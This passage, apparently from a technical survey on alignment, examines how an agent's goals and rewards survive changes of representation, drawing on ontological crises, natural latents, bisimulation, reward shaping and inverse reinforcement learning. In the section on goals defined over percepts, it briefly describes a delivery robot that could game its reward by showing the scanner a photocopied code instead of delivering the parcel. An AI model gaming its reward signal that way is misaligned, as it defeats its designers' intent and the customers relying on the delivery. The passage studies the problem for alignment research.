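In a robot experiment from November 2026, freezing the encoder did not protect the old policy. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, which they call an editor, to correct the actions of a large robot policy whose own weights stay fixed. They trained the editor, which has an encoder and a controller, on 112 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and then on one new task. To test whether changes in the encoder caused the forgetting they saw, they repeated this with the encoder frozen and checked during training that its weights had not changed.

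| New task | Encoder | Success on the new task afterwards | Success on 16 old tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | Trained | 99% | 88.1% → 3.1% |
| Bowl onto plate | Frozen | 93% | 92.5% → 7.5% |
| Wine onto cabinet | Trained | 90% | 81.9% → 3.1% |
| Wine onto cabinet | Frozen | 94% | 92.5% → 6.9% |

With the encoder frozen, success on the old tasks still fell from 92.5% to about 7%, well below the roughly 24% that the robot policy achieves with no editor. Training the controller was enough on its own to overwrite the old behaviour. This is expected from the formula above, because freezing the encoder fixes the overlap between the latent states of different tasks but doesn't make it zero.

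Each row is a single run in simulation, so the difference between 3% and 7% may be chance. The main result is unlikely to be chance, because success on the old tasks also ended at about 5% over three seeds with a trainable encoder. The size of the drop depends on the type of editor. The editor used here had a fixed limit on the size of its corrections. Another type, which is penalised for large corrections, kept 25% success on the old tasks without any special measures. When half of each training batch was recorded data from the old tasks, that type kept 54%, with no loss on the new task. The same measure raised the limited editor only from 5% to 21%.

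A simpler protection is to save a copy of the old controller. As long as the encoder is frozen, the copy works exactly as before, and the engineer can train a separate controller for the new task. The whole editor takes up only 22.7 megabytes, so several versions need little storage. If the encoder changes, the saved controller no longer matches it, and the engineer has to save the old encoder too or translate between the old and new representations.

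Freezing an encoder often makes little difference to performance. On the new tasks above, the editor did about as well with a frozen encoder as with a trainable one. *GOALPOST* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that plan with a learned model and adapt that model while in use. On tasks with seven object shapes, the agents succeeded 64.0% of the time with the encoder frozen and 63.9% when part of the encoder adapted too. But if a new task needs a distinction that the encoder doesn't already make, a frozen encoder can't learn it.

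### Freeze, translate or re-plan

| Option | When to choose it | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder | The current representation still makes every distinction the task needs | A saved copy of the controller, and a separate controller for each new task. *BIFROST* freezes the encoder before training any controller | Training a shared controller further can erase old behaviour, as Huang, Lin and colleagues found |
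| Translate between representations | The new representation makes the same distinctions in a different code | The exact inverse map, or paired observations from which to estimate one. *UniLatent* trains one encoder to match the other instead | An estimated map is slightly wrong, which cost little in CarRacing but much in LunarLander |
| Re-plan or retrain | The old policy isn't constant on the merged states, or a split has made a better policy possible | For planning, merged states with equal or nearly equal optimal values, and for learning, enough exploration | The new policy can be worse than the old one, even on a finer representation (2.8 instead of 9 in the running example) |

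## Translating a reward into a new set of states

An agent that re-plans after a change of representation needs to know the rewards for its new states. Many agents can learn these by acting, because their environment keeps sending rewards however they represent its states. An agent that plans with a stored reward function can't rely on this, because the function is defined over the old states, so someone has to rewrite it for the new ones.

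### When every new state has an old counterpart

Suppose an engineer refines a representation, so that each new state $y$ lies within exactly one old state $\phi(y)$. Composing the old reward function with $\phi$ gives a reward function on the new states:

$$r_{\text{new}}(y,a) = r_{\text{old}}(\phi(y),a).$$

If the delivery robot used to treat the front and back doors as one state that pays 10, each door now pays 10.

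Composition preserves the reward but not necessarily the best policy. Suppose the robot can take a short or a long corridor, and its new model splits the short one into "dry" and "flooded". Both states have zero reward, but the short corridor is flooded on most days, and the robot gets stuck when it is. A robot that re-plans will now take the long corridor. The new distinction changes its behaviour even though no one has assigned a reward to flooding, because floods affect whether the robot reaches the door. The old policy remains optimal if each new state has the transition probabilities that the old model assigned to the old state containing it, because merging the new states back is then a bisimulation.

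Composition does not settle whether a new distinction should matter in itself. Colthurst (2013) gives the example of a robot that believes its world is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. Its goal is a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is. The utility of position $x$ is $x$. The robot then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten within each old one. Composition assigns utility 0 to the first ten positions, 1 to the next ten, and so on. Colthurst thinks the robot would really want something smoother, such as $x/10$ for new position $x$.

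The two functions can lead to different behaviour. If the robot is rewarded only for its final position and loses 0.05 for each step, it stops at position 90 with the staircase function. With $x/10$, each further step adds 0.1 to the reward, so the robot continues to 99.

Colthurst considers every utility function on the new states whose average within each old state equals the old utility, and picks the most plausible according to a prior. The prior expresses what he calls meta-preferences, such as a preference for functions that are smooth, symmetric or simple to compute. His own $x/10$ doesn't quite qualify, because its averages are 0.45 too high, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without affecting the robot's choices.

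The old goal doesn't determine these meta-preferences, so the designer has to choose them. Colthurst imagines a robot that is risk-averse about one resource and later discovers another. The robot might or might not be risk-averse about the new resource too, and he thinks neither answer is right in advance.

*Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests judging the new ontology itself, meaning the set of states or entities that an agent's model uses. An agent should accept a new ontology only if it leads to the same optimal choices when projected back onto the old one. Taken literally, this is too strict. The robot that learns about floods changes its choice of corridor, so it would have to reject the new model even though the model helps it deliver more parcels. The essay's own example of a regression model suggests a better rule, since an upgrade there counts as an improvement if it reduces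 the squared error that the old model was fitted to minimise. By that rule, the robot should accept the model that includes floods, because using it earns more of the old reward.

### When the old states have no counterpart

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent's model is classical physics, so its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all. Its goal is still defined by the movement of atoms, and there is no obvious $\phi$ to compose it with.

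De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many former goals no longer make sense.

Even a precise goal may need translating when an agent's state representation changes. *Ontology identification* considers an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is clearer than most, because one can define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. But the agent's representation of carbon atoms may change.

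De Blanc proposes a method for models with finitely many hidden states. After each action $a$, the model moves to a new state at random, with probabilities given by a matrix $T^a$ that has one column for each previous state. It then produces a sensor reading, with probabilities given by a matrix $A$ that has one column for each new state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one. Both models must have the same actions and the same possible readings.

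The translation $\phi$ gives, for each new state $j$, a probability distribution over old states $i$. The new utility is the average of the old utilities under this distribution:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_0(i).$$

An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. So no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst, even if the new model contains things the old one couldn't describe.

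De Blanc has three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from names, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly such a matching.

Only the last is useful in practice, because there is no need for a method of replacing a model with an identical one. De Blanc expects the last one to apply because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

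To find $\phi$, he also looks for a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. One can predict the effect of action $a$ in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying $a$ there and translating the result back. In matrix form this is $\psi T_0^a \phi$, which should be close to $T_1^a$. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. The method therefore minimises

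$$\sum_a D(T_1^a \,\|\, \psi T_0^a \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_a D(T_0^a \,\|\, \phi T_1^a \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

(The formula in de Blanc's paper multiplies the sensor matrices by a map on both sides, but their dimensions don't allow this. The version here follows his description in words.)

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the divergence is $\sum_k P_k \ln(P_k/Q_k)$. It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are equal, and infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to something that can happen under $P$.

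The criterion resembles bisimulation but omits the reward. It has to, because the new states don't have a reward yet.

### A corridor with one more location

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and believes that the corridor has four locations. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five locations.

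His program started from random maps, improved them in small steps, and found several local optima. The table shows the best $\phi$ from ten runs. Each row gives the probabilities that a new location corresponds to each of the old ones.

| New location | Old left end | Old second | Old third | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
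| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each old end location corresponds to the new location at the same end, and the new middle location is about equally likely to correspond to either of the two old inner locations. The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the agent still goes to the right end.

If the goal had been to stand in the left half of the old corridor, the new utilities would be (1, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The old goal didn't specify a value for the middle location, so a utility of about half is reasonable. This example shows that a probabilistic $\phi$ can sometimes smooth out Colthurst's staircase, as noted in a reply to his essay.

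The translation predicts movement poorly. Moving right from the second of the five locations leads to the third. To predict this through the old model, one translates the second new location into the second old one, moves right to the third old one, and translates back. The result is the third new location with probability 0.283 and the fourth with probability 0.715. Translating the third new location into the old model and back returns the same location only 28% of the time. The goal is preserved because it concerns the right end, which has its own sensor reading and which both maps match exactly.

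The corridor is also an easy test, because almost everyone would agree on the answer. De Blanc finds the right end the most plausible choice and says that one step short of it would stretch plausibility. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticises the usual examples of such crises because it's fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve them. Success in the corridor is therefore weak evidence about cases like the quantum one. The method is also impractical for large models, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc.

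Commenters on jimrandomh's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011), a forum post about the paper, raised two objections. One was that choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that it is too early to look for algorithms. The other was that de Blanc doesn't explain why he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. The second objection has a partial answer, because the total treats the two models alike. Exchanging them, along with $\phi$ and $\psi$, only reorders its terms. Putting the real model's probabilities first is also defensible, since a translation then gets an infinite penalty for ruling out something that can happen. But other measures of distance might give different translations, and de Blanc offers no argument that his is the right one.

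Colthurst doubts that an agent usually needs to construct $\phi$, because the evidence for a new model tends to include that map. Special relativity, for instance, set an upper limit on velocities and described how to combine them under the new rules. The argument seems right for scientific theories that people develop from earlier ones. It's less convincing for neural networks, because separately trained encoders come with no map between them.

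### Two rooms with different utilities

De Blanc's criterion doesn't distinguish between two old states if swapping them leaves every transition and sensor probability unchanged. The translation may therefore exchange them even if their utilities differ.

Suppose a robot's world consists of a red room and a blue room. The robot can stay or cross to the other room, and it has no colour sensor, so its readings are the same in both. The utility is 1 in the red room and 0 in the blue room. An engineer replaces the robot's model with one that has the same structure, but with the red room named X and the blue room named Y.

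Two translations reach the minimum of zero, because both reproduce the effects of staying and crossing and predict the same readings. One matches X with red and Y with blue, and the other does the reverse. The utilities of X and Y are then either (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on where the search starts.

The same thing happens in larger models. Let $P$ be the matrix that swaps the two old states. If the swap changes no probabilities, then $P T_0^a P = T_0^a$ and $A_0 P = A_0$. Now replace $\phi$ with $P\phi$ and $\psi$ with $\psi P$. The prediction for the new model stays the same, because

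$$(\psi P)\, T_0^a\, (P\phi) = \psi T_0^a \phi, \qquad A_0 (P\phi) = A_0\phi,$$

and the other two terms compare the same columns in a different order. So every solution has a twin with the same score in which the two states have changed places. The only exception is a $\phi$ that mixes the two states evenly, which erases the difference in utility. A better search or a different divergence wouldn't help, because the problem follows from the requirement that $\phi$ depend on structure alone.

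How much harm this does depends on what the robot knows. If it has no idea which room it is in, the wrong translation changes nothing, because its expected utility is 0.5 whether it crosses or stays. The wrong translation also does no harm if the robot translates its beliefs the same way as its goal. A robot that knew it was in the red room will then believe it is in Y, value Y, and correctly stay put.

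But suppose the engineer correctly starts the new model with the robot in X. With the wrong translation, the robot crosses to the blue room and stays there. Its utility is 0 on every step instead of 1, even though the translation has a perfect score. One matched example would prevent this, such as a record that the robot was in X when the old model placed it in the red room. Such an example provides the same kind of information as the anchors that connect an encoder to another network's controller.

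### Concepts that any adequate model must contain

De Blanc starts from two given models and looks for the best translation between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts in a model are certain to translate into any other model. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, and two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's model explains these with a latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's with a latent $\Lambda^B$. There are two assumptions:

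- *Agreement on observables.* Both models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$ together.
- *Mediation.* In each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once one knows the latent. The latent accounts for everything that either observable reveals about the other.

Alice's latent satisfies a further condition, redundancy, if each observable alone determines it, so that $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

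The theorem is that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses under the assumptions, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given any value of Bob's latent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. By redundancy, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal. Two independent variables that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

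For the "only if" part, Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob may also use $X_2$ instead, so Alice's latent must also be a function of $X_2$. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy.

The main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any moderately large region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the details of one region provide almost no information about those of another region some distance away. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent.

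This suggests that de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent can keep its goal. Its new model has no classical atoms, so their positions can't serve as the observables, but detailed instrument readings from two regions might. If the quantum model predicts the same readings and explains how they are related, its latents must approximately determine the temperature. Some function $g$ then maps the new latents to temperatures, and the agent can compose its old utility function with $g$, as in the easy case. In the exact case, $g$ is easy to compute. For any value of the new latent, one takes a reading $x_1$ that is possible under it and applies $f_1$.

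The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In one example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The median of a batch records whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches usually have the same median, so seeing one leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The batches are independent given the bias, so the theorem applies, and anyone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. An agent with a goal about the median could therefore restate it in terms of the bias with little error. A goal about the bias can't be restated in terms of the median, because a coin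 with a bias of 0.6 and one with a bias of 0.9 nearly always have the same median.

Another example is a Markov chain in which, over a long period, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest changes so much that its starting value no longer matters. The stable part is an approximate natural latent between the first and last states. For a robot that wanders around one floor of a building, the floor is such a latent but the robot's position on it isn't. A goal about the floor would therefore carry over to a new model, but observing the first and last states doesn't guarantee that a goal about standing at a window would. If the robot starts using the lift, the floor changes too, so what counts as natural can depend on the agent's behaviour.

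### Goals without a natural latent

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose Alice wants a door to be shut. The door is open or shut with equal probability, and each of two sensors independently reports its state correctly 90% of the time. The state of the door explains why the sensors tend to agree, but neither reading is enough to determine it. Bob can leave the door out of his model. He treats the first reading as fundamental and predicts that the second will match it 82% of the time, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. His predictions about the readings are the same as Alice's, but nothing in his model corresponds to the door being shut.

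More data can fix this. If the door doesn't move while each sensor takes 100 readings, either sensor's readings alone will almost certainly reveal its state, so that state is an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones. More readings don't help with the red and blue rooms, because no number of readings reveals their colour.

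The assumption that both models make the same predictions is a serious limitation, because agents usually adopt a new model when the old one has made wrong predictions. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent that starts at the left end and keeps moving right will see the right end after three moves, while the new model predicts four, so the theorem doesn't apply to these sequences of readings. It requires agreement on only two observables, so it may still apply to some part of the world where the old model was accurate, as Newtonian physics is at low speeds.

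Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about concepts, and it doesn't show that the things people value are natural latents. They do cite evidence that different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts. For instance, babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers can merge separate neural networks. This makes it more likely that an ordinary concept such as "diamond" has a counterpart in another model. I expect translation to work less well for a concept such as "easy to understand", which depends on the mind doing the understanding.

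A concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate into a particular new model, since the theorem shows only that a translation isn't guaranteed for every model. Colthurst's question can remain open even for a natural latent. If the new model divides one old temperature into several kinds of state, composition gives them all the same reward, and someone still has to decide whether that is right.

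### Goals defined over percepts

An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to percepts, meaning what arrives through its sensors. Its model of the world may change completely, but the set of possible percept sequences stays the same. De Blanc's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which always tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. Ordinary reinforcement learners are similar, so many of them can simply relearn their values after a change of states.

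De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal comes from a system outside the agent, which the agent may try to manipulate. Suppose the delivery robot receives its reward when a scanner reads the code on a parcel at the customer's door. If the robot's goal is defined over percepts, it has no reason to prefer delivering the parcel to holding a photocopy of the code up to the scanner. De Blanc would rather write the intended change directly into the utility function, but doing so makes the goal depend on an ontology.

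A goal defined over percepts also needs translating when the sensors change, such as when an engineer replaces a camera. De Blanc's method wouldn't provide that translation because it assumes fixed sensors, and he lists new sensors as a remaining problem.

### Keeping the original ontology

An agent might also never change its ontology. If its designers write both its goal and its initial beliefs in terms of one set of entities, it can only explain its observations in those terms. Its goal then always applies, so no ontological crisis can occur.

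How well this works depends on what the original ontology can express. An agent certain that the corridor has four locations cannot explain a fifth. If its beliefs allow for failed moves, it can conclude that moving right from an inner location fails a third of the time. Its goal of standing at the right end still makes sense, and it will still get there, but its predictions are worse. After the first step, the agent needs exactly three more moves to reach the right end, but its model assigns a probability of only 8/27, or about 30%, to arriving in exactly three.

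A richer ontology can fit the observations better, but perhaps in a way that nobody intended. An agent that can think only in terms of classical atoms might explain quantum effects by supposing that its surroundings are simulated on an enormous classical computer. Its predictions could be excellent, but a goal about the movement of atoms would now refer to the atoms of the imaginary computer, not to those of the air in the room. The unchanged utility function would no longer correspond to what the designers meant.

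The agent could instead be allowed to predict with any model but required to evaluate outcomes in its original terms. People arguably do something similar when they correct satellite clocks for relativity but plan their days as if time passed at the same rate everywhere. The agent would still need the map $\phi$ to describe its new predictions in the old terms.

De Blanc suggests that programmers write the utility function for one ontology they understand, and that a program translate it into a family of others before anyone turns the agent on. For the corridor, the family might include an ontology for every possible length. An agent that is unsure of the length can then average over the possibilities, because all the translated utilities are on the same scale. This works as long as the family contains an adequate model of the world. If the agent discovers a side passage, it has to translate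 the goal itself, and no programmer will have checked the result.

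## Correcting or learning a reward after states have been merged

Once states have been merged, the new states cannot express rewards that differ between the merged states. A corrected or newly learned reward may therefore be impossible to translate, even if the map from old to new states is known exactly and the old reward carried over perfectly. Designers often correct a reward after seeing how an agent behaves with it, or learn one from human behaviour, and by then the representation may be fixed.

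### The broken vase

A robot delivers a vase, which is broken on arrival with probability 0.3. The robot can then leave or run a repair routine, and either action ends the episode. The original reward ignores breakage, so leaving gives 0 and repairing gives −1 whether or not the vase is broken. The two arrival states, broken and intact, are therefore bisimilar, and merging them preserves optimal behaviour and values under this reward.

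Then the designer notices the omission and charges 5 for leaving a broken vase.

| Policy | Vase broken | Vase intact | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only if broken | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Always repair | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always leave | −5 | 0 | −1.5 |

A robot that can tell the two states apart earns −0.3. After the merge, only the last two policies remain, and choosing between them at random earns an amount in between, so the robot can earn at most −1. No reward for the merged state can recover the missing 0.7, because a reward only affects which of the available policies the robot prefers.

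The corrected reward also becomes harder to interpret. In the merged state, leaving has an average reward of −1.5, which combines the designer's penalty of 5 for a broken vase with the 30% chance that a vase breaks. If a better gripper cuts breakage to 10%, the average should be −0.5 and the robot should always leave. Someone then has to recalculate the reward even though the designer's penalty for a broken vase hasn't changed.

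An encoder that is still training won't necessarily separate the states by itself. Once the robot settles on always repairing, every arrival gives −1, so its ordinary experience provides no training signal to separate them.

### Which corrections a merge survives

An exact bisimulation still passes the model test after a reward correction if and only if, for each action, the new reward is the same in all states merged together, because the transition half of the test doesn't depend on the reward. Raising the penalty for a repair from 1 to 2 meets this condition, but adding a penalty for breakage doesn't.

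The looser tests give less protection when the reward changes. In the earlier example, every action gives a reward of 9 immediately in one state and 10 a step later in the other. At a discount of 0.9, both states are worth 9, so they pass the $Q^*$ test. If the designer raises the later reward to 20, the second state becomes worth 18 and the pair no longer passes, even though the rewards in the two merged states have not changed.

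Freed and colleagues acknowledge this limit for VIBES, their method for training encoders towards a bisimulation. VIBES learns an abstraction for a single reward, so it may discard information that another task needs, and "the representation must be relearned when the reward changes". They contrast it with DreamerV4, which learns from unlabelled video without reference to a task. This avoids tying the representation to one reward, but requires a much larger model and much more data.

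One option between these extremes is to require a merge to work for several rewards at once. Merged states then also agree on every weighted sum of those rewards. A designer who suspects that breakage matters, but doesn't yet know how much, can add a second reward that is 1 when the robot leaves a broken vase and 0 otherwise. This keeps the two arrival states separate, so the designer can set the penalty for breakage later.

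Successor features apply the same idea to values, and Freed and colleagues mention that they may be better for transferring policies. For each action, the agent stores the discounted amount of each feature it expects to encounter under a given policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, changing the weights immediately gives that policy's new values. But this works only for features chosen in advance. A representation that had to serve every possible reward couldn't merge any two states, since some reward would differ between them.

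### Shaping rewards that separate bisimilar states

Designers also change rewards to speed up learning, without meaning to change the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one such change, potential shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as follows. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for terminal states, and replace the reward $R$ by

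$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The reward here may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$. Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the first state's potential remains, so shaping lowers the value of every action in $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$ and preserves their order.

Reward shaping can have a very large effect on learning. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested it in a 49-cell gridworld with four rooms and a reward only at the goal. Without shaping, the agent needed 20,570 episodes to reach 95% of the achievable reward. With the optimal value function as the potential, it needed 15. With hand-picked bonuses that didn't come from a potential, it never reached 75% of the achievable reward.

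Although shaping preserves the best policy, it can destroy a bisimulation. In the vase example with its original reward, suppose the intact arrival state has a potential of 5 and the broken one has a potential of 0. In the intact state, leaving now gives −5 and repairing gives −6, while in the broken state they still give 0 and −1. Leaving is better by 1 in both states, but the rewards differ by 5 between the states, so the bisimulation distance between them rises from 0 to 5. The merge now passes only the action-only test and Cao and Zhou's test on differences between actions, and neither makes re-planning safe.

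Suppose the robot first chooses how to carry the vase. Carrying it slowly keeps it intact and gives a reward of 0, while carrying it fast breaks it and gives a reward of 1. The original reward does not depend on breakage, so fast is better by 1. With shaping and a discount of 0.9, the slow route gains $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ on arrival and loses the same amount one step later, so fast is still better by 1. After the merge, both routes lead to the same state and receive the same averaged deduction later. The planner then compares 4.5 with 1 and chooses the slow route, so the potential now acts as a bonus for intact vases. If the designer had given the potential of 5 to broken vases instead, it would have acted as a bonus for breaking them.

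A potential is safe if it has the same value for all merged states. Bisimilar states have the same probability of entering each group, so shaping with such a potential changes their rewards by the same amount. The optimal value function is safe in this sense because bisimilar states have equal optimal values.

In principle, a designer could also use the effect on purpose. Training an encoder on the shaped vase reward favours keeping broken and intact vases distinct, even though the optimal policy does not depend on the difference. If the designer later adds a penalty for breakage, the robot can still represent whether a vase is broken.

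### Goals that no reward expresses

Even before states are merged, some tasks in some environments have no matching Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for each of three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent can take.

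One example is the task "always move the same direction" in a gridworld, where any of the four directions will do. A Markov reward can't make exactly these four policies optimal, because optimality is decided separately in each state and this task requires the actions to match across states. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each cell that both policies visit, and an agent that mixes them there does equally well.

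In the vase example, merging the broken and intact states reduces the number of sets of acceptable policies that a reward can express from nine to three. The robot has four deterministic policies on arrival, which form 15 non-empty sets that a designer might call acceptable. Before the merge, a reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal for $3 \times 3 = 9$ of these sets, because it can make leaving, repairing or both optimal when the vase is broken, and independently do the same when it is intact. A reward for the merged state allows only one such choice, so it can express only three sets: always leave, always repair, or all four policies. The six sets lost include "repair only if broken".

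In general, merging states can remove tasks from the set that rewards can express but cannot add any, because every reward on merged states is also a reward on ground states that treats some of them alike. Merging can seem to make a new task expressible when it actually removes the agent's ability to do anything unacceptable. For example, if an engineer merges all cells of the gridworld into one state, each deterministic policy always moves in one direction, and even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the designer.

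A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by accepting policies that aren't exactly optimal. Suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that repairs intact vases and leaves broken ones. No reward makes the other three policies equally good and this one worse. But a reward of 1 for repairing a broken vase or leaving an intact one gives the three acceptable policies values of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the unacceptable one a value of 0.

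Abel, Dabney and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite MDP or shows that none exists. It solves a set of linear inequalities that require acceptable policies to do better than policies that differ from one of them in a single action. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

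An engineer could run this test before and after a proposed merge. Both runs should use the real environment's dynamics, because the abstract MDP may misdescribe what happens next. The second run should only allow rewards that are equal across merged states. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the result also depends on which environments the reward has to work in.

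### Rewards learned from behaviour

If a designer can't write down the right reward, an algorithm can try to infer it from an expert's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Many rewards usually explain the same behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which ones, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the expert chooses actions.

One common model is a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on how much better they are. This behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.

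Suppose the robot carries a vase across a room and breaks it 30% of the time. The true reward is −5 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't. All four rewards below give an expected reward of −1.5, so we can't use the expert's behaviour to distinguish between them.

| Reward | Vase breaks | Vase survives | Expected at 30% breakage | Expected at 10% breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
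| Equal | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Reversed | 0 | −2.14 | −1.5 | −1.93 |
| Extreme | −41.75 | 15.75 | −1.5 | 10 |

If the breakage rate falls to 10%, the four rewards give different results. Under the reversed reward, the better gripper even appears to make things worse. A suitable choice of the two rewards can produce any number in the last column, because there are two equations in two unknowns. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value.

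Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much rewards that fit the same expert can differ, using a distance that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 being the distance between a reward and its negative. In the environment where the expert acted, all rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational expert are at distance 0 from each other and rank policies in the same order. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the distance between these rewards can reach 1. It can also reach 1 if the discount factor changes, unless actions never affect where the agent goes.

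These worst cases show that the data can't guarantee a good reward, but a learning algorithm won't necessarily pick a bad one. Preferring rewards of small magnitude doesn't solve the problem, though. The pair of rewards with the smallest sum of squares that fits the vase data is about −0.78 for a break and −1.81 otherwise. At 10% breakage, this pair gives an average reward of −1.71 instead of the correct −0.5.

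The result about changed transitions also requires a reward that can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, which removes the ambiguity. But carrying the vase then has a fixed reward of −1.5, which is also wrong at 10% breakage, because the reward can't depend on whether the vase breaks.

### When a new representation changes the transition function

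A change of representation can cause this problem even when the world stays the same. Suppose a room has carpet, where 10% of vases break, and tiles, where 50% do, and an encoder merges the two floors into one state. The expert spends half its time on each floor, so 30% of vases break in the merged state. If the robot then keeps to the carpet, the rate in its own data is 10%. The merged state's transition function has changed because the robot divides its time between the floors differently from the expert, and the learned reward may have any of the values in the table's last column.

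Splitting the floors after learning the reward has a similar effect. The robot now applies a reward learned at 30% breakage to carpet, where 10% of vases break, and tiles, where 50% break. Carrying a vase is worth −0.5 on carpet and −2.5 on tiles under the true reward, but −1.93 on carpet and −1.07 on tiles under the reversed reward. The robot therefore prefers tiles, where more vases break.

Two kinds of change avoid this. A one-to-one recoding only renames the transitions, so a reward translated the same way keeps its meaning. A merge that passes the model test is also safe if the expert's data and the robot both use the merged states, because the weights then don't affect the transition probabilities.

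Planning with skills that last several steps can change the discount factor per step. If each skill takes five steps but the agent still discounts by 0.9 per decision, the factor per step rises to about 0.98. An engineer can prevent this by discounting according to how long each skill takes.

More varied data can also reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues recommend learning from several environments, and in the vase example, behaviour at a second breakage rate supplies the missing equation. People can also provide data by comparing short stretches of behaviour. If they make mistakes in the way the model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparing a delivery that breaks the vase with one that doesn't reveals the difference of 5 directly, which observing the expert's carrying can't do, however many observations there are.

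That helps only if the learned reward takes the full observation as input. If it instead takes the merged state from the first vase example, the person's preference for intact vases looks like random noise, because both deliveries end in the same merged state.

### Designing a reward on merged states

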